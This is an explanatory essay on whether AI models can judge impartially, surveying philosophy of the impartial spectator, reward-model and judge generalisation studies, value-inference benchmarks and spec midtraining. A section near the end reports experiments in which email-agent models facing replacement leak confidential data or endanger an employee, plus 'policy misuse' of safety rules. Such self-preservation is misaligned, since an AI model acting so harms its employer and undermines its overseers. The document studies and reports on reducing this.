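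A model trained on a fixed body of text risks a similar failure. Tomczak argues that an AI system with no knowledge from outside its society can't be a meaningful impartial spectator, and that its suggestions might amplify the errors in people's moral judgements. But the text can contain outsiders' views. Talkie's sources presumably include translations, travellers' reports and protests by people the majority ignored, and current models learn from the writing of many societies. A model might even work out an objection that no outsider had written down, much as Smith expected people to imagine a spectator who wasn't there.

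A fixed model would have to build an outsider's objection from its training text, and its users would struggle to tell whether a real outsider would recognise that objection. The model could therefore be impartial among the people its training text represents well, and might partly make up for the absence of others by imagining their views. Fully open impartiality would require that outsiders could challenge the model's verdicts, and that developers or users acted on what they said.

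### An advisor that starts from the user's values

Giubilini and Savulescu propose software that would bring people closer to Firth's observer. They argue that people often fail to meet their own standards. Someone who wants to recycle a cup may not know which bin to use, and people who believe in equality may still have racist intuitions that distort their judgement. Users would enter their values into an "artificial moral advisor", which would gather the relevant facts and rank the options by how well they fit those values. A user might look for a restaurant that serves only humanely raised meat, and a government might look for an effective response to an epidemic that respects privacy and liberty as far as possible.

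Firth's observer judges what is right, whereas the advisor tells users what they ought to do if they hold certain principles. Giubilini and Savulescu accept this limited relativism because it respects users' autonomy and gives the software a way to select relevant facts. The advisor would be consistent, unaffected by emotion, and disinterested unless its user asked it to favour someone. It wouldn't be normal in other respects, but they suggest that the user and the advisor together would be. They wrote before current language models existed. *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor* presents a later design that combines several language models.

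The advisor could help with detachment from the sample, since it would apply a user's principles to choices the user had never faced. It would do much less for detachment from the standpoint, because it replaces the outlook of the training data with the user's. In 1930, it would have helped someone who objected to interracial marriage act on that objection. For this reason, Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues (2025) object in *Beyond Ethical Alignment* that the advisor could become an echo chamber for its user's moral views.

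Giubilini and Savulescu anticipate this objection and argue that surprising advice would make users reflect. A utilitarian user might learn that their principles require them to give half their income to charity. They could decide to give a third, or conclude that utilitarianism demands too much. Either response would be a step towards reflective equilibrium, which the advisor would have helped by showing them what their principles implied. But this depends on the advice surprising the user and the user being willing to reconsider, and the man in 1930 might have found his advice entirely reasonable.

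Giubilini and Savulescu would have moral experts help to design filters, such as a ban on advice about killing or stealing, to restrain users with cruel aims. Galatolo and colleagues answer that deciding where to draw such lines is itself a moral judgement. The filters would therefore reflect their designers' standpoint, and the advisor couldn't be neutral between moral outlooks. This objection isn't decisive, because societies already enforce some basic rules on people who reject them. The ban would also be useless to the transplant surgeons, because the software would have to determine whether taking the heart was killing before it could apply the ban. Giubilini and Savulescu concede that such an advisor would be unreliable in the rare cases where killing may be acceptable.

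Galatolo and colleagues would start with abstract values, such as fairness and loyalty, instead of fixed rules. A model would work out what each value requires in the situation. It would then predict the consequences of each possible action, compare them with those requirements and explain its reasoning. Users could challenge a particular step even if they were unsure about the verdict. However, someone would still have to choose the initial values.

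Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, raise the different concern that people who rely on moral advice may lose the skill of judging for themselves. They argue that advisors improve people's motivation by inspiring them to act morally, not merely by telling them how to act. Both points concern whether the advisor would make people better, a separate question from whether its advice would be sound.

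### No stake, but perhaps no sympathy

Unlike most people, a language model has no income to protect when it judges a tax policy, which removes one common cause of partiality. But it may also lack the sympathy that Hume and Smith considered essential to moral judgement.

Tomczak proposes an AI system as an external version of Smith's spectator, to supplement a person's conscience. He is responding to three criticisms of Smith: that the spectator absorbs its society's biases, that people have no clear procedure for consulting it, and that they can't tell in advance whether its advice is justified. An AI system might be less biased if it were trained on more varied circumstances than any one person experiences, and people would at least know how to consult it. Tomczak accepts that the third problem would be much harder to solve, because even people who understood how the system reached its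 verdict might be unable to tell whether that verdict was better justified than their own.

Tomczak describes the machine as a dispassionate extra layer of assessment, but also says that an impartial spectator must understand emotions, because true sympathy is impossible without them. Smith's spectator approves of an act by sharing the feelings behind it, which a dispassionate machine couldn't do. Giubilini and Savulescu instead ask what emotions are for. Disgust, for example, can alert people to a possible wrong, although it is often unreliable. They think software could perform such functions better than emotions do.

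How strong the objection is depends on what sympathy contributes. If a judge needs it mainly to know how badly an act hurts someone, a model may be able to learn this from what many people have written about grief, fear and humiliation. Hume's general point of view already requires people to judge by feelings they don't currently have. A model with no sympathy would also have no bias of its own towards people close to it, though it could learn that bias from text.

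Text is a poor substitute for sympathy when a kind of suffering is missing from it or writers dismissed that suffering. A nurse may notice distress that no medical record mentions. A model's lack of sympathy is therefore a weak objection to its judgements about familiar, well-described harms, but a stronger one when the harm is new or writers have neglected it.

Tomczak gives a separate reason to doubt such systems in unfamiliar circumstances. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, models that forecast sales and critical supplies failed because shoppers and hospitals behaved in ways the training data didn't cover. As a partial solution for moral decisions, Tomczak suggests that one AI system could consult several specialised moral agents, each dealing with a single ethical problem. But the main system would still have to recognise which problems a new case raised, and Armstrong's puzzle about the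 chicken suggests that a language model may fail at this step.

Models may not always lack a stake, either. Neuman argues that agents with lasting memory and long-term goals may benefit from acquiring resources or continuing to operate, even if they have no conscious wish to survive. Such an agent might be partial when advising a company on whether to replace that agent. Neuman suggests that a veil of ignorance would then have to hide whether the chooser was a human or a machine.

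### A view from everywhere

Rawls sought impartiality by imagining people who don't know who they are. Neuman suggests that a language model might instead approach it by combining what it has learned about many identities. The training text contains arguments by rich and poor people, conservatives and progressives, but the model doesn't live as any of them. Neuman calls the result a "view from everywhere", in contrast to the philosopher Thomas Nagel's "view from nowhere", and treats it as a hypothesis to test.

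Critics of impartiality give a reason for including identities instead of removing them. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young argued in 1990 that ideals of impartiality can suppress differences between social groups and let a dominant group present its own viewpoint as universal. Neuman describes the worry that asking people to forget their race may mean asking them to forget what racism has done to them. If the people who suffer a harm understand it best, a judge who excludes their experience is likely to underestimate it.

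A model could draw on that experience only if its training text described it well, and Neuman acknowledges that the text does not represent all people's lives equally. Educated and wealthy people write and preserve more of it, English has a privileged position, and many descriptions of marginalised groups come from outsiders. Talkie's descriptions of itself fit this pattern. Repetition, filtering and later training also give some documents more influence than others. A minority view with a coherent literature may shape a model more than a common intuition that few people have defended in writing.

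Young's criticism therefore also applies to a view from everywhere. A reader who knows that a judge is a rich man can allow for his position, but may not think to do the same for a model that has no position of its own. Neuman warns against treating a model's language about rights, tolerance and inclusion as neutral. These values may be defensible, but they could also reflect the norms of particular educational and technological institutions.

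Neuman gives four possible explanations of a model's apparently impartial answers. Suppose a model prefers policy B, which gives everyone 6, and says that nobody should be left behind. It may be reasoning as Rawls does, protecting whoever is worst off regardless of identity. It may be averaging the positions in its training text, if most of them favour equal shares. It may be repeating the dominant views of the academic, legal and journalistic institutions that produced much of that text. Or its developers may have rewarded language about fairness and inclusion after its initial training. The model could give the same answer in the same words in all four cases, so Neuman proposes tests that change people's identities and compare models at different stages of training.

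The explanations differ in how detached they imply the model's judgements are. A model that averages its sources will share any prejudice found in most of them. A model that repeats institutional views will share the blind spots of those institutions, and one that follows its developers' preferences will share theirs. Only the first explanation, that the model follows an impartial rule, would give people a reason to expect fair treatment for a group that the sources had neglected. Even then, that rule would be one of several impartial rules, and Harsanyi would still object that the model had chosen the wrong policy.

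The explanations may also overlap. A model could have learned from academic writing to protect the worst off, as many students of Rawls did. Learning the principle this way wouldn't count against the model if it applied the principle consistently, including to people the academics had overlooked.

Developers could give neglected groups more influence by adding their writing or increasing its weight. They would then have to decide whether to weight groups equally or by population, vulnerability or past exclusion, and whether to include hateful views as part of human diversity. Neuman concludes that no neutral answer exists. Correcting the scores in the water dispute was easy only because the example assumed that all four claims were equally good.

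Another possible remedy is to ask a model to answer as a member of the missing group. Neuman points out that a model might copy a group's vocabulary, or match its average survey answers, without reproducing how its members weigh conflicting interests or disagree among themselves. A more accurate simulation could help a government anticipate objections to a policy, but it wouldn't replace consultation, because the people affected also have a right to take part. Neuman would therefore use models as advisers and leave authority with accountable institutions in which those people can participate.

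## How reward models and model judges perform on unfamiliar material

A model that advises institutions will eventually encounter material that its training data didn't cover. Researchers have measured how much accuracy models lose when this happens, mostly using reward models and model judges because it is easy to count how often these pick the better of two answers. Few of the tests involve moral questions, but they do show how well a model's learned standard for judging answers works on unfamiliar material, which is the point on which the first two views differ.

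### From one dataset to another

LeVine and colleagues created unfamiliar material by translating familiar summaries. A more realistic test is to train a reward model on one set of comparisons and try it on another collected by different people. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) did this in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, using six public datasets, three about the helpfulness of answers and three about their harmlessness. They trained reward models with 8 billion parameters from the openly available Llama and Qwen model families.

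The table shows how often the Llama reward models chose the preferred answer in the helpfulness datasets. Guessing would give 50%.

| Trained on | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on Anthropic Helpful | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 67.8% | 72.6% | 71.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3% | 64.7% | 77.3% |

A fair test compares reward models on the same dataset. The reward model trained on HelpSteer3 scores 79.3% on familiar comparisons and 61.0% on Anthropic Helpful, a fall of about 18 points. But a reward model trained on Anthropic Helpful scores only 72.6% there, so nearly 7 of those points come from comparisons that are harder or noisier for any model. The other 12 or so come from having trained on different material.

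That loss averages 5.2 points across both families and all six datasets. In the full results, it averages about 8.4 points for helpfulness and only 2.0 for harmlessness. The pattern reversed on one harmlessness dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF. The Llama reward model trained on it scored 89.3% on its test comparisons, while one trained on RAIL, with less than a third as much training data, scored 96.5% on the same test comparisons. Changing datasets usually lowers accuracy, but how much depends heavily on the two datasets involved.

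Le and colleagues mainly studied what happens when reliable labels are scarce. In their "weak-to-strong" experiments, a small model learned from the original labels, then labelled further comparisons to train a large model. This imitates people supervising a system more capable than they are. On familiar comparisons, it often worked. After training on HelpSteer3, the large Llama model scored 75.7%, compared with 74.0% for the small model that had labelled its training data. On Anthropic Helpful, however, the large model scored 54.4%, not far above guessing.

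Training on a single dataset may have overwritten useful features that the large model acquired from its general training on text. Representation anchoring is meant to prevent this by keeping a frozen copy of the model from before the training on comparisons. For each answer, the method measures the average squared difference between the internal activity of the two versions and adds a small multiple of it to the usual training penalty. The model can still learn from the comparisons, but it is penalized for moving away from its earlier way of representing text. With a multiplier of 0.0001, accuracy on Anthropic Helpful rose from 54.4% to 61.2%, and accuracy on HelpSteer3 itself rose to 77.6%. A multiplier a hundred times larger gave only 58.2% on Anthropic Helpful, so the model evidently needs some freedom to change.

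Anchoring helped less on average. Without it, the large models scored 6.4 points lower on unfamiliar datasets than reward models trained on those datasets, and with it they scored 5.5 points lower. A gap of 5.2 points would remain even if the large models had learned from the original labels. Anchoring removed most of the harm that came from the small model's mistakes, but almost none of the harm that came from changing datasets, because preserving a model's general knowledge doesn't teach it what a different group of annotators wanted. In one case, a Qwen model trained with anchoring on HelpSteer3 scored 56.8% on Anthropic Helpful, below the 59.4% of its small teacher.

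The supervisor may be unfamiliar with the material too. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) trained small image classifiers on clear photographs, then had them label distorted ones. For 11 of 19 kinds of distortion, the large model trained on these labels was less accurate than the small classifier that supplied them. Classifying photographs is very different from judging answers, but people who rate an AI system's work in a field they don't know may be in a similar position to the small classifiers.

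### Changing the prompts and the answers separately

Le and colleagues' datasets differ in their prompts, answers and annotators, so the results can't show which difference reduced performance. LeVine and colleagues had already tested two of these changes separately, and found that translating the answers reduced performance more than translating the prompts. They also inserted, deleted and replaced words at random, and accuracy fell less than they expected even when a prompt had become entirely random. Their reward model could apparently tell good summaries from bad ones while relying little on the text being summarised, perhaps by recognising good writing.

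Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, used changes of both kinds to compare two ways of learning from the same comparisons. One is to train an explicit reward model. The other is to train a language model directly on the comparisons, after which it can also act as a judge. Its implicit score for an answer *y* to a prompt *x* is:

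r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

Here π(y|x) is the probability the trained model gives to the answer, π₀(y|x) is the probability it gave before this training, and β is a constant. If training doubled the probability of one answer and halved that of another, the model scores the first answer higher, even if it would still write the second more often.

The explicit reward models did better than the implicit ones in 52% of experiments on familiar comparisons and in more than 90% on unfamiliar ones. Lin and colleagues report a mean drop of 3% for the implicit models and a largest drop of 7%, apparently measured against the explicit ones. The explicit models also did better when the researchers changed only the prompts, from Reddit posts to news articles, and when they changed only the answers, by having a newer model write them.

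A gap of 3% is small, and the models, which have 2 to 7 billion parameters, are now old. More importantly, results on familiar data did not reveal the gap. In this respect, the two kinds of reward model resemble the honesty rule and the length rule, which no test on familiar pairs could distinguish.

### Newer answers for an older judge

Whenever a better language model appears, judges trained on older models' answers have to grade the new model's answers. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reproduced this situation with language models released between June 2024 and March 2025. The weaker and mostly older models solved 17–26% of a set of competition maths problems, and the stronger ones solved 42–50%. For each problem, the researchers paired a correct and an incorrect solution from the same model, so that a judge couldn't succeed by recognising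 which model wrote better.

Three judges were trained on the older models' solutions and three on the newer models' solutions to the same problems. Each test pair appeared twice, with the order reversed, and a judge earned credit only if it chose the correct solution both times, so random guessing would score 25%. The table shows results for judges trained both to imitate good explanations and to prefer them over bad ones. They were tested on the newer models' solutions to problems that none of the judges had seen in this training.

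| Judge | No special training | Trained on older solutions | Trained on newer solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.8% | 55.3% | 59.3% |
| Ministral-8B | 29.1% | 53.3% | 60.9% |
| Mistral-24B | 38.0% | 65.2% | 71.1% |

These judges scored 4.0 to 7.6 points lower when trained on older data. Across all three training methods, the drop ranged from 0.3 to 7.6 points and averaged about 4. On a second test, which used multiple-choice questions in subjects such as law and psychology, it ranged from 1.3 to 4.4 points.

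Singh and colleagues also emphasise that every judge trained on older maths solutions did worse on newer ones, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. This is weaker evidence of a problem with unfamiliar answers, because judges with no special training also did 2.7 to 4.7 points worse on the newer solutions. Some of the fall probably comes from mistakes that are harder to spot.

In the same table, training on older solutions raised Mistral-24B's score on newer ones by 27 points, compared with 33 points for training on newer solutions. For each of the three judges, training on older solutions produced between three-quarters and nine-tenths of the improvement that training on newer ones did. Some of this improvement may come from learning to give the same verdict whichever order the solutions appear in, which would help with any solutions.

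The loss was smaller when judges trained on newer maths solutions were tested on older ones. They scored between 3.3 points lower and 2.1 points higher than judges trained on the older solutions. A developer who can train only one judge should therefore use the newest answers available.

### When the better answer depends on the request

A reward model that gives little weight to the prompt can still do well when one answer is better for everyone, but it should fail when the better answer depends on who is asking. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests the second case with 1,097 tasks in conversation, writing, reasoning and safety. Language models wrote four answers to each task, which differed in formality, conciseness, technical detail, objectivity and structure. A model then wrote four prompts for each task, each making a different answer the best choice. In one task, a prompt asks for a precise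 legal definition of armed robbery, which favours a short, formal answer. Another asks for an explanation for teenagers at a community safety workshop, which favours a long, casual one.

Chance performance in this design is what a reward model would achieve if it ignored the prompt. Such a model would always rank the four answers in the same order, so it would put the right answer first for 25% of prompts and score the right answer above a wrong one in exactly half of the comparisons.

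Of 24 reward models, Qwen3-235B was the best at choosing the right answer from four, doing so 49.27% of the time. It is a large language model that the researchers asked to rank the answers. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model trained specifically to score answers, came within about 0.1 percentage points of it on that task and had the best score in two-way comparisons, 69.97%.

A score of 49% is better than it may sound, because the right answer has to beat three others. If a reward model judged 70% of comparisons correctly and its mistakes were independent, it would choose the right answer from four only 0.7³ = 34% of the time. The smaller model did much better than that, so its mistakes must be concentrated in particular cases. Real users often leave their preferences unstated, but this prompt was written to make the user's preference plain, and the model still favoured the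 wrong style in three comparisons out of ten.

Zhou and Li also worded each prompt in three ways. The smaller model ranked all four answers in the same order under all three wordings in 58% of cases, compared with 16% for Qwen3-235B. Two judges with nearly equal accuracy can therefore differ greatly in how much an irrelevant change of wording affects them. Consistency does not necessarily indicate accuracy, because a reward model that ignored the prompt would also be perfectly consistent.

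The test is better evidence about style than about values. Models wrote both the prompts and the answers, and people checked only a fifth of the tasks. The test also has no familiar requests for comparison, so the results show how well reward models adapt to different requests but not how much accuracy they lose on unfamiliar ones.

### Looking for disagreement

Any large sample of comparisons includes many that are easy for every reward model. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, looked instead for the comparisons on which two reward models differed most. They took 1,000 prompts from six public benchmarks, rewrote them to be more varied and complex, and collected five answers to each from a pool of 20 language models. After rescaling every reward model's scores to run from 0 to 1, they calculated the discrepancy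 between reward models A and B on each pair of answers:

|(A₁ − A₂) − (B₁ − B₂)|

Here A₁ and A₂ are A's scores for the two answers, and B₁ and B₂ are B's. Suppose A scores the answers 0.9 and 0.2, while B scores them 0.3 and 0.6. A scores the first answer 0.7 higher than the second and B scores it 0.3 lower, so the discrepancy is 1.0.

The competition compared ten reward models in all 45 possible pairs. For each pair, the researchers took the ten comparisons on which the two models disagreed most and had Claude Sonnet 4 choose the better answer, so the competition needed only 450 verdicts.

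The reward models' agreement with the arbiter ranged from 24.9% to 91.6%, measured only on comparisons where two reward models favoured different answers. The arbiter can agree with only one model in each pair, so the average must be close to 50% however good the models are. The lowest-scoring model disagreed with the arbiter in about three-quarters of these comparisons, but it could still be accurate on ordinary ones.

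Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the reward model that came last in the competition, ranks much higher on RewardBench 2, an established benchmark with fixed questions. Luo, Cao and colleagues conclude that such benchmarks may overestimate how well a reward model performs on new material. The RMGAP results make that conclusion less certain, because the same model won 68.0% of its comparisons there, close to the best score. The model that scored highest in RMGAP's two-way comparisons also finished only seventh in the competition.

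Perhaps the two tests measure different abilities. The competition may also favour some reward models because of how their scores are spread. If A's scores are far apart and B's are close together, the largest discrepancies will mostly be cases where A has a strong preference and B has almost none. A is then tested on its most confident verdicts, while B is tested on near-ties. The ranking also depends on the arbiter, which is itself a model judge and had to decide the cases on which the others disagreed.

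### Whether the material is really unfamiliar

All these tests rely on researchers' assumptions about what a model has already seen. A reward model usually starts as a language model trained on much of the web and is then trained on comparisons. Lin and colleagues point out that the initial training data is not public for the models they used, and LeVine and colleagues point out that developers don't always release the comparison data either. All six of Le and colleagues' datasets are public, so text from an "unfamiliar" dataset could have been in a model's initial training data. Such overlap, called contamination, makes the measured drop in performance too small.

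Singh and colleagues tested judges on new solutions to problems that had appeared in the judges' training with other solutions. The Mistral-24B judge trained on newer solutions scored 81.3% on these, compared with 71.1% on problems it had not trained on. This contamination added 10 points, more than the largest gain from training on newer solutions. A test with newly written answers can therefore still overstate how well a judge handles unfamiliar problems if the judge trained on the same questions.

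Luo, Cao and colleagues rewrote the questions, which makes memorised wording less useful. But a rewritten maths problem may still require a familiar method. If researchers change the problem enough to rule this out, they may also make it harder, and then a lower score could be due to difficulty rather than unfamiliarity.

LeVine and colleagues tested a simple way to detect unfamiliar material from a reward model's own scores, which was to classify a comparison as unfamiliar if both answers scored low. Given one English comparison and one with translated answers, this method correctly identified the translated one 73% of the time. The figure was 63% when only the prompts were translated and 77% when both prompts and answers were, compared with 50% for guessing. A weakness of the method is that two bad answers on a familiar subject should also receive low scores.

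The reward model's confidence was also a poor guide to its accuracy. LeVine and colleagues found that the average difference between how confident it was and how often it was right was 14.5 percentage points on the original English summaries and 20.0 when the answers were in another language. In the experiments with random words, accuracy at first fell faster than confidence, and confidence fell to match it only when the answers were nearly nonsense. The reward model was therefore most overconfident about slightly strange answers, which are also the ones a person is least likely to notice.

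### Agreement with annotators

In most of these tests, "accuracy" means agreement with whoever supplied the labels. People chose between answers for Anthropic Helpful, several annotators graded each comparison for HelpSteer3, and GPT-4 rated the answers in UltraFeedback. If a reward model trained on HelpSteer3 is less accurate on UltraFeedback, it may have scored the answers badly, or it may have applied the HelpSteer3 annotators' standards where GPT-4's were different. Training one reward model on both datasets would help distinguish these explanations. If that model did well on both, a single standard could fit both sets of labels, and the first model's lower accuracy would mean it had failed to learn that standard from HelpSteer3 alone.

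Agreement can even rank two models in the wrong order. Suppose annotators identify the better answer 80% of the time, and a reward model does so 90% of the time, with independent mistakes. The two agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

A second reward model that copied the annotators perfectly, mistakes included, would be right only 80% of the time but would score 100% on the test.

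Annotator errors distort a reward model's measured accuracy more on unfamiliar material, because the annotators may find it unfamiliar too. Jeon and colleagues give the example of a radiologist who misreads scans from a machine they haven't used before. If annotators' accuracy fell from 80% to 65% on new material, a reward model that was always right would appear to lose 15 percentage points of accuracy.

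Collecting more labels reduces the effect of careless slips, but not of mistakes that most annotators share, such as a common prejudice.

Singh and colleagues avoided this difficulty by using problems with known solutions. Their results are the best evidence here that judges make more mistakes on unfamiliar answers, rather than just disagreeing with a new set of annotators. But whether a maths solution is correct is much closer to a question of fact than of value, and most questions of value have no known solution.

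### What the losses imply for the first two views

Le and colleagues' reward models mostly did clearly better than guessing on new datasets, which we wouldn't expect if learned judgement were closely tied to its training data. When reward models trained on original labels were tested on another helpfulness dataset, their advantage over guessing was about two-thirds that of models trained on that dataset. For harmlessness, it was more than nine-tenths. Always choosing the longer answer would have scored only 56–59% on the helpfulness datasets, so length alone can't explain those results, although the datasets may share other surface features. The judges that learned from older maths solutions also kept most of their gains. These results favour the view that there is a pattern for models to learn, at least across datasets as similar as these.

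The evidence supports the more careful version of the first view, which says only that doing well in training is no reason to trust a model on new material. Across the 24 transfers between datasets, reward models trained on original labels ranged from 13.9 points worse to 7.3 points better than models trained on the target data. Lin and colleagues' two kinds of reward model performed equally well on familiar material but differed on new material. A developer who had only the results on familiar material could not have predicted either outcome. Training on comparisons from the new material, as this view recommends, was the most dependable remedy.

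These tests also leave out the hardest conditions. Fixed sets of comparisons mostly don't show the effects of over-optimisation, in which training steers answers towards a reward model's mistakes. Nearly all the new material was new only in its wording, source or difficulty, so annotators could still apply standards they already had, which they couldn't do in the case of the transplant patient.

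## Whether models learn a value or the surface feature that came with it

A patient always picks doctors who take time to explain the treatment options, even if it means waiting longer for an appointment. These doctors all happen to specialise in family medicine. An AI assistant booking the next appointment could look for a doctor who explains things well or for a family doctor, and the patient's past choices support both. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to introduce a test of whether language models learn the value or the surface feature. The problem is the same as with the honest answers that were always longer, but the test covers hundreds of combinations of values and surface features.

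### One user's choices, two explanations

Each prompt lists a user's past choices between two AI tools, and the model has to predict the user's next choice. In one item, the tools are legal assistants. The examples pair a value with a surface feature, and the final question swaps the pairing.

| Option | Value | Surface feature |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen in every example | Preventing harm | Frequent updates |
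| Rejected in every example | Correcting past errors | Few updates |
| Final question, first option | Preventing harm | Few updates |
| Final question, second option | Correcting past errors | Frequent updates |

A model that predicts the first option in the final question has followed the value, and one that predicts the second has followed the surface feature. The benchmark's score is the share of questions on which a model follows the value. A model that always followed the surface feature would score 0, and random guessing would score about 0.5.

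The values are six duties adapted from the philosopher W. D. Ross, such as honesty and justice, and five social values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as tradition and security. GPT-4o proposed the surface features. Crowdworkers rated 38 pairs of them, and the researchers kept 20 pairs that people considered shallow, evenly balanced and relevant to many kinds of AI tool. A language model then wrote the choices, which are set in eight fields, including healthcare and finance. For each field, the researchers drew 50 combinations of values and features. They showed each combination with 5, 20 and 40 examples and asked ten questions at each length, for a total of 12,000 questions.

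Nine models followed the value 30% of the time on average, ranging from 23% for GPT-4.1 mini to 40% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. More examples made almost no difference, with averages of 31% for the shortest prompts and 30% for the other two lengths. On a smaller set of 1,302 questions, the researchers also tried two changes to the prompt.

| Prompt | Nine models | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
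| Prediction only | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| A 50-word explanation before the prediction | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| An instruction to go by the user's underlying values | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.30 |

The models scored lower when they wrote an explanation first, and their explanations often mentioned the surface features. This is mild evidence that reasoning in words does not by itself lead a model to the deeper consideration. The evidence is only mild because 50 words allow little reflection and the models were not built to reason at length.

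### What the examples justify

A score of 0.30 need not be a failure, because every example in the prompt fits both explanations equally well. A model that initially assigns a 70% probability to updates being the reason should still do so after 40 examples. The flat scores suggest that the models already had an expectation before the test, perhaps that people choose software for how it behaves day to day, and that nothing in the prompt could change it.

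Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that predicting the value-based choice isn't always reasonable. They also call the perfect pairing of value and feature a worst case, because a real user's choices would usually include some that separate the two.

The low score under explicit instructions is harder to justify. Once the prompt says to go by the user's underlying values, it no longer matters whether most people care about updates, yet the models still followed the value only a third of the time. But when told which of two values a user preferred, models picked the matching option 95% of the time, and people did so 91% of the time. Ashkinaze and colleagues conclude that the difficulty is in inferring the value from the user's choices, rather than in applying it.

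The wording of the options may have added to that difficulty. The researchers did not allow the options to name either value but let them mention the surface features openly. In the legal item, the options the user chooses all mention regular or frequent updates in similar words. The same options express harm prevention as avoiding "pitfalls", checking for "risks" and "proactively avoiding mistakes". The last phrase is close to the rival value of correcting errors. Many people might pick the frequent updates here too. The human participants always learned the values by name, so their scores don't measure how well people would do on the main task.

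Some values were easier to detect than others. Models followed tradition 51% of the time and universalism, which concerns everyone's welfare, 42% of the time. They tended to follow values they rated as distinctive and uncommon. For example, a tool that respects religious custom stands out more than one that avoids harm. This explanation is tentative because the researchers looked for it after seeing the results.

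The benchmark also tests prediction rather than judgement. A model could rank preventing harm above frequent updates and still predict that this user wants the updates. The models were not trained on the examples, although Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that the results reveal leanings acquired in earlier training. The newest of the nine models dates from April 2025, and developers have since released far more capable ones, so 0.30 is not an estimate for current systems. Size didn't help among the nine. In three of five comparisons within a model family, the smaller model followed the value more often.

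### Explaining the examples beforehand

Unlike the benchmark's imaginary users, developers who train a model can explain their choices. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) tests a way of doing this. Some developers write a "model spec", a document that describes how their model should behave. They usually teach it by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, in this case conversations in which an assistant behaves as the spec requires. Li and colleagues add an earlier stage called midtraining. Between general training on text and fine-tuning, they train the model on many synthetic documents that discuss the spec and the reasons behind it.

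In their simplest experiment, Li and colleagues used fine-tuning conversations that express preferences about cheese, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. Someone might have these preferences because they like affordable things, because they like American things, or just because of taste. The researchers wrote one spec that explained the preferences by affordability and another that explained them by attachment to America. They trained two copies of a small language model, Llama 3.1-8B, each on documents about a different spec, then fine-tuned both on the same cheese conversations.

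The copies then differed on topics unrelated to cheese. The first preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Models trained on the documents but not the cheese conversations showed the same tendencies more weakly.

A toy calculation suggests why the two stages work better together. Suppose the affordability documents leave a 30% probability that the model should prefer affordable things, 3% that it should prefer American things and 67% that it should have neither preference. Now add five cheese choices. Either of the first two hypotheses predicts all five with certainty, but a model with neither preference would make each choice half the time, so it would make all five with a probability of only 1/32.

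| Hypothesis | After the documents | After five cheese choices |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer affordable things | 30% | 85% |
| Prefer American things | 3% | 9% |
| Neither | 67% | 6% |

The conversations make it likely that there is some value to learn, but affordability is still ten times as probable as attachment to America, as it was after the documents. Without the documents, if both values had started at 3%, the same five choices would have left each of the three hypotheses at about a third. A neural network doesn't literally calculate this way. The table also leaves out the hypothesis that the model should like only these particular cheeses, which would fit every choice too.

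Training can therefore determine which of two values a model learns when both fit the same examples. In Armstrong's method, a person chooses after the system has found both candidates, whereas here the developers explain their choice in advance, so they must already know what they want. Developers could presumably write documents that led a model to extend "death" by either the brain rule or the heart rule, and the experiment gives no reason to expect the model to learn one more easily than the other. Someone would still have to decide which rule to teach, and therefore whether the model should say that the surgeons may take the patient's heart.

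### Agents that face replacement

Li and colleagues also tried the method on a more serious problem, in which a model working as a company's email agent discovers from the messages that the company may replace it. The model can try to prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking confidential data or putting an employee in danger. Each fine-tuning example was a single question and answer, so the training data looked nothing like the tests. The spec explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgement and why harmful means are hard to justify when one's knowledge is limited. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence.

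The table shows how often two models took a harmful action. The middle column refers to an established method, fine-tuning on conversations that included written reasoning.

| Model | Starting rate | Fine-tuning with reasoning | Documents, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

These are large improvements, and neither the documents alone nor the fine-tuning alone produced anything similar in size. The test situations were new in form, but their subject was less new because the spec had discussed self-preservation at length. The tests also measure conduct, and a model may stop leaking data without getting better at judging a stranger's dilemma.

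With enough fine-tuning, the documents may become unnecessary. Li and colleagues varied the number of fine-tuning examples from 1,250 to 80,000. Qwen2.5-32B needed about a fortieth as many examples to reach the same performance when it had also trained on the documents. But fine-tuning Qwen3-32B on many conversations with reasoning brought harmful actions close to zero with or without the documents, at which point the test was too easy to reveal any remaining difference.

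Another experiment compared three versions of the spec, all with the same five rules. One gave only the rules, one added explanations of the values behind them, and one added detailed subrules of about the same length as the explanations. Both additions made the models behave better and reduced what Li and colleagues call policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets its safety rules to justify a harmful action. For Qwen2.5-32B, the misuse rate was 20% with the bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. For Qwen3-32B, the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%.

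People who think new cases call for reflection expect explanations to help, because a reason can apply to cases that no rule covers. The comparison partly supports this view. But subrules also improved behaviour, which suggests that covering more cases in advance is a reasonable substitute, at least when the new cases resemble ones the rule writers could foresee.

### Patterns that came with the values

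In *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind adapted the method to a much more capable model, Gemini 3 Flash. They wrote a list of good traits, then had a larger Gemini model generate training documents, such as blog posts and emails, describing a world in which Gemini had those traits. The larger model also generated training conversations in which an assistant displayed the traits while giving advice on difficult personal problems.

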